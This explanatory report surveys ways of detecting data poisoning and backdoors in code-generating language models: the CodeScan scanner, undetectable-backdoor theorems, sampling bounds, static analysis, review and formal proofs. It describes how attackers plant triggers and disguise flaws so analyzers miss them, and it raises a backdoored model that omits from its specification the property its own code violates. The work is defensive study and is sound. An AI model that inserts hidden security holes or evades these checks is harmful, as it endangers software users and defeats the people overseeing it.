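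*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora et al., 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that needs neither the model's weights nor the trigger. It relies on a side effect of poisoning: a model that has learned a harmful passage tends to complete it when given the first token, even without the trigger.

The tester chooses a type of vulnerability and collects 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code that stop just before the security-sensitive line. CodeScan adds one candidate token to all 20, lets the model continue, and repeats this for every token in a vocabulary. For each token, it compares the structure of the 20 continuations line by line, ignoring variable names, so `name = file.filename` and `fn = upload.filename` count as the same.

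If 16 continuations share a structure and the other four all differ, CodeScan keeps the common pattern. If the groups have sizes 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, no structure dominates and it moves on. To separate these cases, it compares the two largest groups and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the continuations are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of continuations in group *i*. The five nearly equal groups have an entropy of 2.30, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five groups. Harmless code, such as a list of the months, can also be repetitive, so CodeScan uses GPT-5 mini to check whether each common pattern contains the chosen vulnerability.

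The researchers trained 84 poisoned or backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each, along with 27 clean ones. CodeScan flagged all 84 and recovered the correct harmful pattern for 81. It wrongly flagged two of the clean models, or 7.4%, though with so few clean models the true rate could be from about 1% to 24%. An earlier scanner designed for ordinary language wrongly flagged 19 of the 27. A CodeScan scan took just under an hour on average. GPT-5 mini used alone took three times as long but detected the poisoned models about as well, with three false alarms, so much of CodeScan's accuracy comes from the reviewing model.

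An attacker might try to evade the scanner by using very few poisoned examples. In the researchers' tests, CodeScan recovered the pattern even at poisoning levels so low that the attack rarely worked. It missed one of three differently written flaws that the researchers planted together in one model, but that flaw was the model's first choice on only one of 20 prompts.

CodeScan's main experiments covered three types of vulnerability, and a smaller experiment included path traversal, the type in the upload handler example. A customer has to guess which types to scan for. The hosted service must also let the customer supply the beginning of the model's answer, which a chat service may not allow. CodeScan would probably miss the tendency CrowdStrike reported, because a moderate rise in many different flaws has no single pattern to recover.

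### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors proves

A backdoor can be much harder to find if its designer controls more than the training examples. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or rejected. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

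The broader result applies to any classifier, as long as the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Alongside the original model, the designer adds a check for a message with a valid signature in the input, such as the 4 and 16 of the toy RSA example. If the input contains one, the altered classifier gives the answer the designer wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original. With keys of realistic length, no efficient test without the private key can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

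This kind of trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because ordinary prompts almost never contain a valid signature. To use it against a coding tool, the attacker would have to plant the signature in something the model reads, perhaps a comment in a library. A backdoor triggered by a company's name is easier to set off, but the company can find it by testing prompts that contain its name.

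The stronger result holds even if the tester can inspect all the weights and training data. The designer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two kinds of small network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof does not carry over to ordinary pre-trained models because it compares tampered weights with a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a large model's trained weights.

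Later work extends the theory, but not to the code generators that companies use today. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) covers language models, but its method relies on a form of program scrambling that is still far too slow to use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deeper networks that meet certain conditions, including a fixed random first layer. Its backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is far from making a model write a chosen security hole.

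Attackers are also limited in what they can hide by poisoning the labels of training examples. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training can teach a model to recognize a trigger, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognize it. The defender needs as many labeled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the rule for the trigger whenever the attack worked, and the attack failed when the rule was too hard to reconstruct. However, the defender must already have examples of the trigger and access to the weights, so the result doesn't help someone looking for an unknown backdoor in a closed model.

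### What a clean sample of prompts rules out

The simplest test of a hosted model is to send it many ordinary prompts and look for harmful code. Suppose the model writes harmful code in response to a share *p* of such prompts. The chance that *n* random prompts all produce harmless code is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

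*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester who finds no harmful code in 300 answers can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below about 1%. With 3,000 answers the limit is 0.1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million answers. This assumes that the tester recognizes every harmful answer. If the tester misses half of them, the limit doubles from about 3/*n* to 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers tested.

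The bound applies only to the mix of prompts that the tester sampled. Suppose the trigger is the company name from the earlier example, which appears in one prompt in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 would probably be clean even if the model wrote harmful code every time the name appeared. If the tester draws from a set of prompts that never contain the trigger, a sample of any size would give no information about it.

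Real models also write code with ordinary flaws, so a tester rarely gets a completely clean sample and has to compare flaw rates with and without the suspected trigger. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% power takes about 410 answers in each group. A company could run this test on its own name fairly cheaply. Testing 120 phrases while keeping the total risk of a false alarm at 5% takes about 1,000 answers per phrase, four times as many as CrowdStrike collected.

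*SecureForge* (2026) automates part of this work. It writes harmless prompts that could lead to a chosen type of vulnerability, collects a model's answers and checks them with a static analyzer. One of its sample commands generates five scenarios with ten answers each. Even if the analyzer never missed a flaw, 50 clean answers would rule out only flaw rates above about 6%, and ten answers to the same scenario provide less information than one answer to each of ten scenarios.

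### Static analysis and tests

A company can also check every program for flaws before releasing it. This works whatever caused the flaw, including a poisoned model or a router that injected code. But many users don't seem to look for flaws. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined 82,843 real conversations in which ChatGPT wrote code, and found that users seldom asked about security, even when the code was vulnerable.

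Static analysis examines code without running it. In the upload handler, an analyzer can mark the visitor's file name as untrusted, follow it through the program and warn if it reaches the save operation uncleaned. This takes little enough computation to run on every commit, and it works well for flaws that match the analyzer's rules.

An attacker can disguise a flaw so that static analyzers miss it. Yan and colleagues describe CodeBreaker, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite vulnerable code until common analyzers, including Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit, no longer flag it. For example, the code can turn off a security check with a variable whose value is computed elsewhere, rather than with the literal `False`. A clean static analysis report is therefore much weaker evidence against sabotage than against ordinary mistakes.

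Tests run the program and check what it does. A typical test for the upload handler sends `photo.jpg` and confirms that the file arrives. Both the safe and the unsafe version pass this test. A test that sends `../../app/settings.py` and checks where the file lands would expose the unsafe version, no matter how an attacker had disguised the code. Booz Allen similarly found that security testing caught the flaws in its study that standard code review had missed.

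Passing functional tests is weak evidence of security. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that 4.3% to 6.0% of the working patches written by coding agents were vulnerable. When an attacker added a bad suggestion to the problem description, the share rose to 40.7%. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) found similarly large increases in ten code models when their context included an insecure instruction.

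Security tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. A malicious handler could clean every file name except those that begin with a secret string of eight letters and digits. There are about 218 trillion such strings if case matters, so random testing would almost certainly miss the right one. A person reading the code would see the strange condition and might question it.

### Review by people and other models

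People often miss security flaws in generated code. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, had participants with programming and security experience write software using ChatGPT while the researchers secretly introduced vulnerabilities. In one version, the researchers changed the account's standing instructions, and 7 of 8 participants missed the flaw. In the other, a malicious browser extension altered the code, and 10 of 13 missed it. Overall, 81% missed the flaw, but with only 21 participants the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 95%. The flaws came from outside the model, but a reviewer who sees only the finished code would face the same task if the model itself had introduced them.

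Recent models do much better on some tests. Yan and colleagues built 300 vulnerable samples covering 15 types of flaw. They disguised half of them to get past static analyzers and the other half to get past GPT-4 as well. The table shows how often three models recognized the vulnerability, with and without a hint about which type to look for:

| Reviewing model | Disguised from analyzers, no hint | Same, with hint | Disguised from GPT-4, no hint | Same, with hint |
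|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 67% | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

All of the samples were vulnerable, so a reviewer that called every program unsafe would have scored 100%. The false alarms on clean models in the scanning experiment suggest that GPT-5 mini did not do this, but they don't show how often GPT-5 mini would reject a company's ordinary code. The samples were also disguised to evade detection by an older model. In one further test, the researchers disguised a flaw to evade detection by GPT-5 and trained it into a model, and CodeScan still found it.

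Results like these may not hold up on real software. According to Nong and colleagues, trained vulnerability detectors have lost more than half their accuracy when researchers moved them from benchmarks to real code, partly because the benchmarks contained near-copies of the training examples. Large language models may have a similar problem, since developers rarely disclose their training data.

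A company should choose a reviewing model from a different developer, because the model that wrote a flaw may also miss it in review. The reviewer also needs a separate connection, so that a malicious router can't change the verdict. The best way to confirm a reported flaw is with a working attack. For example, if the reviewer reports that an upload handler is unsafe and supplies a file name that overwrites the settings file, the company can test that file name instead of relying on the reviewer's judgment.

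### Comparing programs from independent models

The developer can ask a second model to write its own upload handler instead of reviewing the first one, then run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Given a file named `../../app/settings.py`, one handler might reject it or save it as `app_settings.py` inside the upload folder, while the other might overwrite the application's settings. The difference draws attention to the flaw even if nobody knew in advance what to look for.

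However, the first two handlers also differ, and both are safe. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and on a large program most of them will be harmless design choices. The developer also has to try an input that makes the programs behave differently. If all the test files have names like `photo.jpg`, the three handlers will behave the same way.

Agreement among models is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. If each of three models writes the unsafe line 25% of the time and their errors are independent, all three do so in 0.25³, or 1.6%, of cases. But models learn from much of the same public code. Suppose that every model fails on the same 20% of tasks, and that each fails independently on 6.25% of the rest. Each model still fails on 25% of tasks overall, but all three fail together on about 20%.

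This method is better suited to finding a deliberate backdoor, because model developers who work separately are unlikely to have planted the same one. The developer using it still needs to check that the models have separate origins, since products with different names may not, as the close match between Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model suggested.

### Proof against a specification

Tests and comparisons try a limited number of inputs, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the code always meets the specification, and a small checking program verifies each step. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. A handler that violated the specification only for a secret eight-character string could not have a valid proof,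 because the proof must cover that string too.

The proof covers only the properties in the specification, which can easily leave out what its author meant. Suppose the company wants uploads to stay inside their folder and writes:

for every file name *s*, path(*s*) begins with `uploads/`

An unsafe handler that puts `uploads/` in front of the visitor's file name satisfies this specification. It turns the hostile name in the example into `uploads/../../app/settings.py`, which begins with the right text. But the operating system goes up one folder for each `..`, so the file ends up outside `uploads/`. The proof is valid even though the handler still has the security hole. A better specification would describe the file's location after the operating system has resolved the path.

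Even that version specifies where the file goes but not what else the handler may do. A malicious handler could save the file correctly and also send a copy to an outside server, so the specification has to forbid every effect other than writing the one file. The specification might also omit a limit on file size, a ban on executable files or a rule about who may upload. Even the safe handler could let one visitor overwrite another's file, because `secure_filename` turns both `app/settings.py` and `../../app/settings.py` into `app_settings.py`. The specification would have to rule that out as well.

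Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything the code relies on, such as the compiler, operating system and libraries. If a proof assumes that a library function cleans file names correctly, but the function has a bug, the application can still be unsafe.

Models can now write specifications and proofs as well as code, which makes the method less work but adds another way for it to fail. A model that omits the code to clean the file name may also omit that requirement from the specification, and a backdoored model could leave out the property that its code violates. The company should therefore have someone who knows the application write the specification, or at least read it, before anyone relies on the proof. This is usually easier than reviewing the whole program, because a specification for the upload handler might take ten lines while the handler and its libraries take thousands.
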